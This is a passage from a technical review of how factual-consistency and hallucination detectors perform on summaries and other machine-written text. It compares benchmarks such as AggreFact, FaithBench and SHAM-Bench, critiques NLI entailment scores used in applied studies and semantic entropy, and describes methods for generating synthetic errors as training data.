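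The choice of datasets also contributed. The old group includes 503 summaries from the FactCC data, on which SummaC zero-shot, SummaC-Conv and QAFactEval scored between 84% and 89%. The leading group has none from that dataset. Three of the datasets contain both old and leading systems, which allows a comparison under a single annotation scheme:

| Dataset | Leading-system summaries | SummaC zero-shot, old to leading | SummaC-Conv, old to leading | QAFactEval, old to leading |
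|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 175 | 69.2% to 57.0% | 72.8% to 60.1% | 77.3% to 54.7% |
| SummEval | 200 | 77.3% to 62.2% | 80.1% to 82.7% | 81.4% to 65.2% |
| Polytope | 34 | 80.2% to 97.1% | 79.1% to 73.5% | 82.4% to 32.4% |

On FRANK, all three evaluators lost at least 12 points, which supports the idea that text from newer systems was harder to check. On SummEval, two of them lost 15 or 16 points, but SummaC-Conv gained almost three.

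The Polytope figures for the leading systems mean very little. Every evaluator's score is a multiple of 1/34, which suggests that all 34 summaries had the same label. In that case, balanced accuracy measures only how often an evaluator gave that label. These scores still count towards the leading systems' averages and affect the ranking. Without them, SummaC zero-shot's average would fall from 63.3% to about 61%, and QAFactEval's would rise from 61.6% to about 64%.

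The XSum comparison is weaker still, because the annotators changed along with the systems. All the old and early-Transformer summaries come from the data of Maynez and colleagues, and all the leading-system summaries from four other datasets. Annotators can disagree a great deal about such summaries. Tang and colleagues found 98 with opposite labels in FRANK and the Maynez data, and corrected them by hand. If the annotators of the other four datasets used a more lenient standard, their labels could hide a loss of accuracy on newer systems.

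Accuracy also had less room to fall on XSum, where SummaC zero-shot was barely better than chance on the old systems and QAFactEval was only ten points above it. The errors may also have changed less, since about 70% were extrinsic in both old and new systems.

Even for a single type of error, accuracy depended heavily on the news source. SummaC zero-shot caught 82% of the summaries with an extrinsic noun-phrase error on CNN/Daily Mail, but only 49% on XSum. That 33-point difference is larger than any drop between old and leading systems in the main comparison.

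### Separate thresholds and a shared one

In the main comparison, ChatGPT answered yes or no, so it needed no threshold. Every other evaluator in the table had a separate threshold for each dataset and each group of systems, chosen on labelled validation summaries. The comparison therefore does not measure the effect of any general rise or fall in scores.

Scores did shift, since every evaluator that used thresholds had a higher average threshold on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum. XSum summaries rephrase their sources more, so even the correct ones tend to get low scores. With one threshold for both, an evaluator would pass too many faulty CNN/Daily Mail summaries or reject too many correct XSum ones.

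Each group of systems had its own thresholds, so a general fall in scores cannot explain why the trained evaluators lost accuracy on CNN/Daily Mail. Their scores probably ranked the summaries less accurately, although thresholds chosen on small validation sets may also have worked poorly on the test summaries.

Tang and colleagues then repeated the test on the leading systems with a single threshold per evaluator. On CNN/Daily Mail, this changed the ranking of the trained evaluators:

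| Evaluator | Separate thresholds | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3% | 61.0% ± 3.9 |
| QuestEval | 63.7% | 70.2% ± 3.2 |
| SummaC zero-shot | 63.3% | 64.0% ± 3.8 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6% | 67.8% ± 4.1 |
| DAE | 59.4% | 65.4% ± 4.4 |

SummaC-Conv fell from first place to last and QuestEval took the lead, though its advantage over the other trained evaluators was not statistically significant. Four evaluators did better with less tuning. A likely reason is that the validation sets for the leading systems contained only 34 summaries from Polytope and 75 from FRANK, so thresholds chosen on them would be unreliable.

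Both tests used thresholds chosen on summaries by the leading systems. Neither measures how well a threshold set on an older generator's text works on a newer generator's text, which is how checkers with a fixed threshold are usually used.

### LLM-AggreFact and FaithBench

LLM-AggreFact, a successor to AggreFact, adds answers and summaries written by large language models. Its test set has 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. Its public leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the datasets, weighting each equally although RAGTruth supplies 56% of the claims.

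As of 15 November 2026, the highest published average was 79.5%, achieved by nimble-v4-max, one of a new class of "decision models" that answer closed questions with probabilities instead of generating text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reached the same average by splitting each claim into parts and asking several models questions about those parts. The table gives the range of scores on some of the datasets for the six published systems with the highest averages.

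| Dataset | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| REVEAL | 88.6% to 91.6% |
| RAGTruth | 87.0% to 90.5% |
| WiCE | 82.7% to 87.1% |
| AggreFact, XSum part | 75.5% to 78.6% |
| AggreFact, CNN/Daily Mail part | 63.9% to 67.8% |
| ExpertQA | 59.0% to 60.6% |

Text from older generators can be harder to check than text from newer ones. Judging by its size, the CNN/Daily Mail part consists of the summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS. The best evaluators score about 20 points lower on these summaries than on RAGTruth, even though RAGTruth's text comes from far stronger language models.

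The format of the summaries may be one reason. The CNN/Daily Mail part pairs full-length articles with summaries of several sentences. Two of the models inside GauntletScore scored 67.1% and 65.8% on it when they judged each summary as a whole, while the complete system scored 76.5%. The text was identical, so the improvement came from the method. Splitting the summaries into parts may explain the improvement, but the system also uses a third model and accepts a claim only at its highest level of confidence.

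The leaderboard sorts its results by dataset, and the datasets differ in task, length and annotators as well as generator. FaithBench (2025) is better suited to comparing generators because ten language models summarised the same 75 passages. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested several evaluators on 745 of the 750 summaries but did not report separate results for each of the ten models.

They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged text that is unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported text that the evaluator flags):

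F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Prompted GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 (0.493) at finding unsupported sentences on FaithBench. The trained evaluators MiniCheck and AlignScore reached 0.378 and 0.348.

### Detectors trained on machine text in SHAM-Bench

FaithBench is one of six datasets that Huang and Lane combined into SHAM-Bench in October 2026. It has 6,461 machine-written texts from six tasks, in which people marked the exact words that were wrong or unsupported. These marks can be used to test detectors that locate errors within a text.

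Two of these detectors were trained on text written by language models, and their error rates differ widely. The RAGTruth detector is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 18,000 human-labeled model responses. PsiloQA is a smaller model trained on GPT-4o-labeled answers that language models gave without access to a source. The table compares them with GPT-5-mini, which received only a prompt. The scores are for finding the exact words.

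| Task | Texts | Words marked as errors | RAGTruth detector | PsiloQA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a given context | 875 | 4% | 0.865 | 0.072 | 0.603 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 900 | 4% | 0.654 | 0.089 | 0.528 |
| Summaries | 3,640 | 29% | 0.469 | 0.359 | 0.495 |
| Translations | 479 | 14% | 0.398 | 0.216 | 0.435 |
| Answers without a context | 415 | 21% | 0.367 | 0.338 | 0.402 |
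| Biographies | 152 | 23% | 0.354 | 0.363 | 0.525 |
| Average of the six tasks | | | 0.518 | 0.239 | 0.498 |

The RAGTruth detector has the highest average, but this is because its own dataset supplies all the texts for the first two tasks and a quarter of the summaries. On the three tasks with no RAGTruth texts, it averages 0.373. The contrast is just as sharp within summarisation, where its F1 is 0.835 on RAGTruth summaries, 0.323 on FaithBench and 0.357 on a set of older summaries, most of them from the BBC data of Maynez and colleagues. Machines wrote all three sets, so training on machine-written instead of human-written text does not eliminate domain shift.

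Huang and Lane trace much of the problem to how common errors were in the training data. Most RAGTruth training summaries contain few or no errors, and the detector trained on them still flags few words on datasets where errors are common. Errors occur in 96% of PsiloQA's training examples, and the detector trained on those flags far too much in texts that are mostly correct. In the biographies, it found 99% of the wrong words, but only 24% of the words it flagged were wrong.

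The benchmark computes F1 for each text and then averages the scores, which makes these differences look larger. A text without errors apparently scores 1 if the detector flags nothing in it, so a detector that rarely flags anything does well on RAGTruth, where errors are rare. But 91% of the older summaries contain an error, so a detector that flagged nothing would score only 0.09 on them. One that flagged every sentence would score about 0.91, since nearly all of these summaries are a single sentence. PsiloQA has the highest sentence-level score on them, 0.906, which probably reflects over-flagging more than skill.

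GPT-5-mini varied least across tasks among the main methods, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth detector. It did best on the three tasks without RAGTruth texts. Its instructions did not depend on a training set with a particular error rate, which may have helped. Reasoning before answering also helped, since GPT-5-mini's average fell to 0.425 without reasoning. However, a method can vary little and still score poorly. Qwen3-4B, a small model, also had a standard deviation of 0.07 without reasoning, but its average was only 0.298.

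The form of the source also affects accuracy. When the source was a structured data record instead of ordinary prose, AlignScore's F1 for finding unsupported sentences was 0.290, and about three quarters of the sentences it flagged were supported by the record. Its training data consisted of pairs of ordinary texts, probably with no such records as premises. AlignScore might well have raised the same false alarms on a person's description of the same record.

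Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Of the 10,066 passages that annotators marked as errors, GPT-5-mini flagged 75% at least partly. GPT-5.4 examined the 2,524 that GPT-5-mini missed and judged the human label questionable in 64% of them. If these judgments are right, about 16% of all the marked passages are doubtful. Annotation standards also vary between datasets. Some annotators marked as few words as possible, while others marked whole phrases, so a detector trained on one dataset can lose accuracy on another even if it finds the same errors.

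SHAM-Bench also cannot isolate the effect of the generator. Length, task, error rate and annotators differ between its datasets, and about 38% of its texts come from summarisation and translation systems that predate modern language models.

### Changing only the generator

Two studies from 2026 come closer to isolating that effect, and their results seem to conflict. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning. This task is not consistency checking, because it has no source document, but it raises the same question of whether a detector works on a new generator. The detector was trained on about 49,000 solutions by GPT-4o-mini, in which other language models had marked the errors.

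The detector's F1 was 0.646 on new GPT-4o-mini solutions that contained errors, but it fell to 0.414 when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions to the same problems. The detector left 96% of the text in correct Gemini solutions unflagged, so it was not simply flagging everything. Min and colleagues found that it worked well on solutions by two other unfamiliar generators, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Qwen2.5 model.

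They then added Gemini solutions and computer code by both generators to the training data. On Gemini's mathematics, F1 rose only slightly, to 0.425. On Gemini's code, previously an unfamiliar task, it rose from 0.224 to 0.682 on one benchmark and from 0.276 to 0.568 on another.

Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find, for example because it solves the easier problems correctly and makes its remaining mistakes on harder ones. If its style had been the main problem, training on examples of it should have helped more. The models that labelled the training data may also have missed more of Gemini's errors, which would have made the added examples less useful.

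In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences between generators. They took human-written reviews of papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and had a language model insert errors into individual sentences. The model followed instructions for 205 types of error, such as replacing the year of a citation, grouped into nine broad categories. A check then discarded edits that left the meaning unchanged.

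Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a detector based on Qwen3-32B using errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted. They then had Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B insert errors in new test sets, using the same list of error types and procedure. The table gives F1 for detecting errors, first in whole reviews and then in single sentences.

| Test set | Errors by Qwen3 | Errors by Mistral | Errors by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
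| NeurIPS, reviews | 0.898 | 0.878 | 0.917 |
| NeurIPS, sentences | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| ICLR, reviews | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| ICLR, sentences | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.942 |

Changing the generator moved F1 by no more than 0.02, and the detector did slightly better on Llama's errors than on errors from the model that supplied its training data. Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector recognises factual inconsistencies and does not rely on one model's style.

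The two results are compatible if detector accuracy depends more on the errors than on the wording. In HalluPeer, all three models followed the same instructions, so the errors stayed similar and mainly the wording changed. In the mathematics study, each generator made its own mistakes, so the errors and the wording both changed. The tasks also differed in difficulty, because the HalluPeer detector only had to decide whether a review or sentence contained an error, while the mathematics detector had to find the exact words that were wrong. The comparison is therefore suggestive at best.

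HalluPeer also contains little machine-written text, because people wrote the original reviews and the models changed only some of the sentences. True-NLI, an entailment classifier trained on MultiNLI, ANLI and similar datasets, was right about only 52% of the reviews in its balanced NeurIPS test, so machine authorship is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure. Reviews mix factual claims with opinions, and checking them can require evidence from several parts of a long technical paper.

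Another weakness of the design is that authorship is again linked to the label, because people wrote the error-free sentences and models edited the faulty ones. A detector could therefore gain accuracy by recognising signs of machine editing. Switching between Qwen3, Mistral and Llama would not reveal this if all three leave similar signs. In a stronger test, the models would also rewrite correct sentences without changing their meaning.

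Errors that people made themselves provide a partial check because they contain no signs of machine editing. Two experts read 1,161 NeurIPS reviews and identified 20 false or unsupported claims about the papers. A Qwen3-32B detector trained on ICLR reviews with inserted errors found all 20, which suggests that it had learned to do more than spot edited text. With so few errors, though, its true detection rate could be as low as about 83%. The same model found 19 without this training, so training on inserted errors did little to improve detection.

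The training reduced false alarms from 29.5% to 22.1% of the error-free reviews, but most of the detector's flags were still wrong. It flagged 272 reviews to find the 20 errors. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, found 17 of the 20 with about three false alarms.

The detector's false-alarm rate was also higher on these reviews than in the test with inserted errors, where its scores on reviews from the same conference imply a rate of about 13%. People wrote the error-free reviews in both cases, so machine authorship cannot explain the increase. The selection of reviews may have contributed, because Lin and colleagues had limited the test with inserted errors to reviews that agreed with the meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' opinions of a paper.

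## Off-the-shelf entailment scores in applied studies

Benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact come with human labels, so their users can tell when an evaluator is wrong. Researchers who test language models for a particular use, such as summarising medical records, often have few labels or none. Some run a ready-made NLI classifier on the models' output and report the share it classifies as entailed. This share can be very low.

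### Clinical-trial summaries

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. Each prompt contained the trial's registry record and an instruction to use nothing else. A small DeBERTa classifier (nli-deberta-v3-small) then took the record as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis. A summary's score was the mean entailment probability of its sentences.

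The average scores were 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. Williams concludes that the record only weakly supports most of the sentences.

As a check, one annotator rated 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Mean entailment had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the combined ratings (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). Unsupported claims were the most common fault, with an average rating of 1.55, and the correlation was weakest for this aspect, at −0.058.

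Williams argues that an invented but plausible claim may get a high entailment score because it does not contradict the record. But a classifier that works as intended would label such a claim neutral and give it a low entailment probability. Averaging over sentences may be a better explanation. One invented claim could earn an eight-sentence summary the lowest rating, but it can lower the mean entailment by at most an eighth. With 51 summaries, a true correlation of up to about 0.22 would also fit the data.

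By the same arithmetic, the ratings cannot confirm the low scores. A summary with seven supported sentences and one invented sentence should score about 0.88, but the annotator could still have given it a 1 for unsupported claims.

The strongest correlation in the study, between the mean contradiction probability and the rating for selective reporting (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.66), seems to have the wrong sign. Williams takes it as evidence that contradiction scores respond to one-sided reporting. But a high rating means balanced reporting, so unless Williams reversed one of the scales, the more balanced summaries received higher contradiction scores. Perhaps this is because balanced summaries more often mention what a treatment failed to do, and negation is a cue for contradiction in human-written NLI data.

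Williams also used the classifier to test whether adding related research abstracts to the prompts made the summaries more faithful. Mean entailment rose by 0.0125, with a p-value below 0.0001. The gap between Gemini and GPT-4o was seven times as large, yet the annotator had found the three models broadly similar. Nobody rated the new summaries, so the small gain could reflect a change in wording rather than faithfulness. Williams calculated the p-value as if the 1,800 summaries were independent, although each trial supplied nine of them.

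### Answers compared with a reference text

In the clinical study, the models' input included the premise. Two other studies compared answers with a text that apparently was not in the models' input.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, Hasan (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B 100 questions about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. The same four models had written the questions from passages in World Health Organization reports and journal articles. Hasan used BART-large-MNLI, a classifier trained on MultiNLI, to compare each of the 400 answers with the passage its question was based on. Hasan counts the 400 answers as 400 sentences, so it is unclear whether the classifier received whole answers.

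It labelled 61.5% of them neutral, 32.8% contradiction and 5.8% entailment. Gemini Pro supplied 22 of the 23 entailments. Hasan calls GPT-4 the only model with none, but Llama 3 also has zero in the results table.

Nobody checked these labels by hand. Hasan planned to compare them with ratings from GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but a file was missing and the reported run used synthetic ratings instead. The NLI scores correlate at 0.906 with a "hybrid factual score", but they make up half of that score, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed.

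Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, used the same classifier on answers to 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Four open models answered each question in under 50 words. The reference was Llama 3.1 8B's summary of people's replies, so both texts in each pair were machine-written. One of the researchers reviewed a tenth of the answers, but nobody checked the NLI labels.

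| Questions | Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health crises | GPT-4 | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Health crises | Gemini Pro | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Health crises | Llama 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Health crises | Mistral-7B | 1% | 74% | 25% |
| Reddit | Gemma 2 9B | 9.0% | 85.8% | 5.2% |
| Reddit | Mistral-7B | 8.7% | 87.0% | 4.3% |
| Reddit | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 90.4% | 5.5% |
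| Reddit | GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 89.4% | 6.9% |

### Why the scores might be low

A low entailment rate could mean that the answers are poor, that the reference text cannot entail even a good answer, or that the classifier fails on this kind of text.

The reference texts explain much of the low entailment count on Reddit. One question is about the strangest unsolved mystery. The reference mentions the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass deaths, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. Gemma's answer, the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, is reasonable, but the correct label for it is neutral. A perfect classifier would therefore also report few entailments, and the study doesn't show how many more a better classifier would find.

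Even the differences between models are hard to interpret. Gemma had the highest entailment rate but by far the lowest BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the references and penalises short texts. Its answers were probably the shortest, and shorter answers contain fewer claims that need support.

The health answers have a similar problem, because a correct fact that the passage omits should also count as neutral. This could explain many of the neutral labels but not the contradictions. The same classifier found contradictions in only 4% to 7% of the Reddit answers, so it does not find them in a third of all machine-written text. Health answers contain dates and case numbers that can conflict with a passage, and some of the 131 apparent contradictions are probably real errors. In others, the classifier may have compared figures for different years or regions, but confirming this would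 require reading the answers.

The reference text is less of a problem in the clinical study, since the record was the models' only permitted source. Even so, some faithful sentences would not be entailed. For example, the prompts told the models to acknowledge missing data, but a statement that the record lists no side effects is a comment about the record and doesn't follow from its contents. The annotator's ratings suggest that unsupported claims were common too. But the classifier may also have failed on long, structured records. Mujahid and colleagues found that expert-written story summaries scored about as low on other evaluators.

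None of the three studies ran the classifier on comparable answers or summaries written by people, so they cannot show how much of the result, if any, comes from machine authorship.

### Ranking answers with inserted errors

NLI classifiers did much better in a test where the researchers knew which answers were worse. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions with reference answers, mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer and then replaced more and more of its facts in four steps. In one example, the model first changed the date of the US Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and by the last step it had the colonies escaping Spanish rule.

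The researchers had a language model split the answers and references into short claims, then compared the claims with a larger DeBERTa classifier (nli-deberta-v3-large). The score was an F1 combining the share of the answer's claims found in the reference with the share of the reference's claims found in the answer. They compared this score with prompted judges, which rated each answer from 1 to 5, and with the factual correctness score from RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit that also splits texts into claims but has a language model compare them.

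The main measure was Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau here compares the order of an answer's versions by number of inserted errors with their order by score. If the score falls each time the number of errors rises, tau is −1. Five versions form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring versions in the score order changes tau from −1 to −0.8.

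| Method | Language model | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| Prompted judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Split claims, NLI classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Split claims, NLI classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |
| Split claims, RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |

The gap between −0.96 and −0.79 is an unfair measure of the classifier's advantage because the two set-ups used Gemma models of different sizes. With Llama 3.3 70B, which both set-ups used, the gap is smaller (−0.94 against −0.86). Part of this smaller gap may come from the judge's five-point scale, which makes ties likely. Splitting may account for much of the rest, since RAGAS did about as well without an NLI classifier. The experiments date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest current judges would perform.

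The task suits an NLI classifier because the references are short (250 to 700 characters) and most of the inserted errors directly conflict with them. Each step also removes correct words, so a simple count of shared words might have done well too, but Gharsallah and colleagues did not include one. They acknowledge that they did not test whether rewording an answer without changing its facts affects its score. Two evaluators mostly found the inserted errors for 20 questions as suitable as errors written by an expert, but this comparison did not check the classifier's scores.

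### A correct order with wrong scores

A classifier can rank answers perfectly and still give scores that are far from the share of claims the reference supports. Suppose the reference supports 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the claims in five versions of an answer, and the classifier scores them 0.30, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06. Kendall's tau and the Pearson correlation with the number of errors are both −1. But a fully correct answer gets only 0.30, and an average score of 0.16 would mean that the reference supports just over half of the claims.

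The applied studies interpret a low average score as weak grounding, so they need the absolute scores to be correct. The perturbation test shows only that scores fall as errors accumulate. For the RAGAS version, however, the researchers also report average scores, which fall from 1 to about 0.2. Their procedure left a fifth of the facts unchanged, so the final average is close to the correct value, which is the kind of evidence needed to trust an absolute score.

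A score that ranks answers well in this test may also compare models unfairly. The five versions of an answer share most of their wording, but summaries by Gemini and GPT-4o differ in length, detail and closeness to the source, and any of these can change the score. The weaker Pearson correlations suggest that absolute scores varied more between questions than the ranking did, although the severity of the errors at each step probably varied too.

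### Grouping answers in semantic entropy

NLI classifiers can also affect a result without anyone reporting an entailment rate. One case is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. It puts sampled answers in the same group if each entails the other, adds up the probabilities p(c) of the answers in each group c and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

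In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Grouping the first two answers gives an entropy of 0.33. If the classifier wrongly separates them, the entropy rises to 0.94 and the model looks far less certain than it is. Wrongly merging answers makes the model look more certain than it is, and the entropy would be zero if "London" were grouped with the other two.

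Several papers have measured such errors. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), McCabe, Melamed and colleagues had an annotator group 100 GPT-4o-mini answers to each of 131 questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) and *Anchor and Check* (2026) report smaller audits.

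| Source | What the audit covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | TriviaQA answers | 92.7% correct |
| Kuhn and colleagues | CoQA answers | 95.5% correct |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Answers sampled at a high temperature | 61% correct |
| McCabe and colleagues | Pairs of answers, several meanings per question | 85% agreement |
| McCabe and colleagues | Pairs of answers, one meaning per question | 89% agreement |
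| *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* | Grouping of sampled answers | 94% correct |
| *Anchor and Check* | 200 pairs that the classifier had merged | 8% clearly wrong |

The results are not directly comparable because the last audit looked only for wrong merges. When the annotator put every answer to a question in one group, any disagreement with the annotator was a wrong split. The NLI classifier split 11% of these answer pairs, and prompted GPT-4o-mini split 20%.

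Small error rates can accumulate across comparisons. When ten answers all mean the same thing, the classifier has to match nine of them to the first. If each comparison independently had a 7.3% chance of failing, the chance of wrongly separating at least one answer would be about 49%. One wrongly separated answer out of ten equally weighted ones raises the entropy from zero to 0.33.

Models wrote all the answers both before and after the drop to 61%, but at a sampling temperature of 1.5 many were nonsensical combinations of words from the source passage. Such text is very different from anything in MultiNLI. The errors in the audit with 94% accuracy also involved typical model output, mostly refusals and hedged non-answers that the classifier had wrongly put in separate groups.

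Classifiers sometimes correctly split answers that agree on the question asked. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes answers that all named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but some added invented details. The short answer does not entail those details, so the classifier was right to reject two-way entailment. Entropy reached its maximum even though the answers agreed on the capital. Extracting the short answer before grouping solved the problem.

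The same paper reports that putting each answer in a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" lowered the entailment probabilities, even for nearly identical answers. Kuhn and colleagues also put the question before each answer but did not have this problem, so the effect may depend on the classifier or the exact template.

### What to check before trusting an entailment rate

Before relying on a reported rate, a reader should look for the following:

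- Scores for text known to be supported. Researchers can run the classifier on sentences copied from the source and on careful summaries by people. If these average 0.3, a model's average of 0.16 is much less alarming.
- A human reading of rejected sentences. Suppose a classifier passes 160 of 1,000 sentences, all correctly, and a reader finds that the source supports half of the other 840. The true rate is then 58%, not 16%.
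- The premise, and whether the model had it when writing. If it did not, a neutral label may only mean that the answer contains something the passage leaves out.
- The unit and the statistic. A mean of 0.16 could come from a few sentences near 1 and many near 0, or from uniform uncertainty. Whole answers are also harder to entail than single claims.
- Input limits. In some of its experiments, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens before the classifier compares them. That may be enough for short answers, but the same limit would remove most of a clinical-trial record.
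- Separate human checks for each model. If the classifier misses more supported sentences from one model than from another, it can rank them wrongly even when its overall accuracy looks good.
- Independent confirmation. Agreement with a combined score is weak evidence if the entailment score is part of it.

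## Training on human-written text with errors added

Off-the-shelf NLI classifiers were trained on short premises and errors that people made up, rather than on whole articles and the mistakes summarisers make. One remedy is to train a classifier on human-labelled summaries, but reliable labels are expensive. FactCC tried to collect them through crowdsourcing, but the annotators disagreed too often. FactCC and several later papers therefore used human-written text as consistent examples, and a program added errors to it to create inconsistent ones.

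This perturbed human text has the right genre and full-length premises, and producing a million labelled examples costs very little. But people still wrote most of the words, so the approach assumes that the added errors are similar enough to a language model's errors that a classifier trained on them will catch the model's errors too.

### Changing a sentence by rule

Suppose an article contains the sentence "Mayor Ana Ruiz said she would close two libraries in June". It also mentions a council leader, Tom Hale, and five schools that need repairs in September. FactCC, the method introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, picks a sentence from the article at random and could change this one as follows:

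| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mayor Ana Ruiz said she would close two libraries in June. | Consistent |
| Back-translation | Two libraries will close in June, Mayor Ana Ruiz said. | Consistent |
| Entity swap | Mayor **Tom Hale** said she would close two libraries in June. | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | Mayor Ana Ruiz said she would close **five** libraries in June. | Inconsistent |
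| Pronoun swap | Mayor Ana Ruiz said **he** would close two libraries in June. | Inconsistent |
| Negation | Mayor Ana Ruiz said she would **not** close two libraries in June. | Inconsistent |
| Noise | Mayor Ana Ruiz said she would **would** close two libraries in June. | Unchanged |

Back-translation translates the sentence by machine into another language, such as French or Chinese, and then back into English. This usually changes the wording but not the meaning. The new names and numbers come from the same article, which keeps the false sentence on topic. Noise repeats or deletes random words. The researchers expected generated text to contain such errors and wanted the classifier to tolerate them.

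The rules produced about a million examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles, half of them inconsistent. A BERT classifier then learned to tell the consistent examples from the inconsistent ones, with the whole article as the premise. The researchers chose the rules after finding that wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common errors in summarisers' output. But each example starts from a single article sentence, so none combines information from different parts of the article, as many real summaries do.

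### Masking and refilling

A swapped name can be easy to spot because it doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*, had a language model write more plausible errors. Their method, MFMA, starts from a human-written reference summary and hides most of its names and noun phrases. It also hides many of those in the article. BART learns to restore the original summary from what remains by minimising

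loss = −Σₜ log P(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, masked summary, masked article)

where sₜ is the t-th token of the original summary. The researchers trained BART on half of the CNN/Daily Mail training set and then had it refill summaries from the other half. Because much of the article is hidden, it often has to guess. For the libraries sentence, it might see "[…] said she would close […] in […]" and write "Mayor Ana Ruiz said she would close five schools in September".

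One of the researchers' examples is a summary about the football coach Guus Hiddink, who was "in charge of Chelsea until end of the season" while also coaching Russia. MFMA made him manager of Russia and "in charge of the country". A model that filled the gaps without access to the article made him President of Russia, which is a much more obvious error.

The amount of masking matters because the program labels every refilled summary as inconsistent without checking it. In an example about a tropical storm, hiding 40% of the article's names and noun phrases produced a near-copy of the reference summary. At 80%, the refilled summary contained a forecast of a significant increase in the storm's strength instead of little change. The best results came from hiding 60% in the article and 80% in the summary.

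In *DocNLI*, Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) built a broader dataset by converting examples from other tasks, such as question answering, into NLI pairs with document-length premises. The dataset also includes news summaries in which a language model without access to the article replaced words or whole sentences.

### Taking a model's less likely choices

Another way to get errors is to use text to which a language model assigns a low but not negligible probability. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) used a model to paraphrase reference summaries and kept the tenth-ranked paraphrase of each. They assumed that this paraphrase was more likely to contain an error than the top-ranked one, and they labelled any new information in it as unsupported. A low-ranked paraphrase of the libraries sentence might be "Mayor Ana Ruiz said two libraries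 would close in June to save money", which adds a reason missing from the original.

*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to single phrases. Its method, FactEdit, removes a subject, verb phrase or object from a reference summary, has a model suggest replacements with the article as context, and uses the suggestions ranked between 5th and 15th. For example, "two libraries" might become "two schools". In a manual check of 500 such replacements, over 90% were wrong. The researchers used the false summaries to train a model that corrects summaries, but the same data could also be used to train a classifier.

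### Controlled rewriting in Falsesum

Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, wanted to choose the type of error as well. Their generator produces either intrinsic errors (garbled source information) or extrinsic ones (added information). It works in several steps:

1. A parser breaks the article and the reference summary into predicates (such as "close" or "repair") and arguments (such as "two libraries" or "Tom Hale").
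2. The program shuffles these into two lists and hides some of the predicates and arguments in the summary. The example might become "Mayor Ana Ruiz said she would […] […] in June".
3. A language model, T5, learns to restore the original summary from the lists, the gaps and a code word, "intrinsic" or "extrinsic".
4. In training, the lists contain the correct pieces when the code is "intrinsic", so the model learns to fill the gaps from the lists. When the code is "extrinsic", the correct pieces are missing and the model learns to make something up.
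5. To create false summaries, the program removes the correct pieces in both cases.

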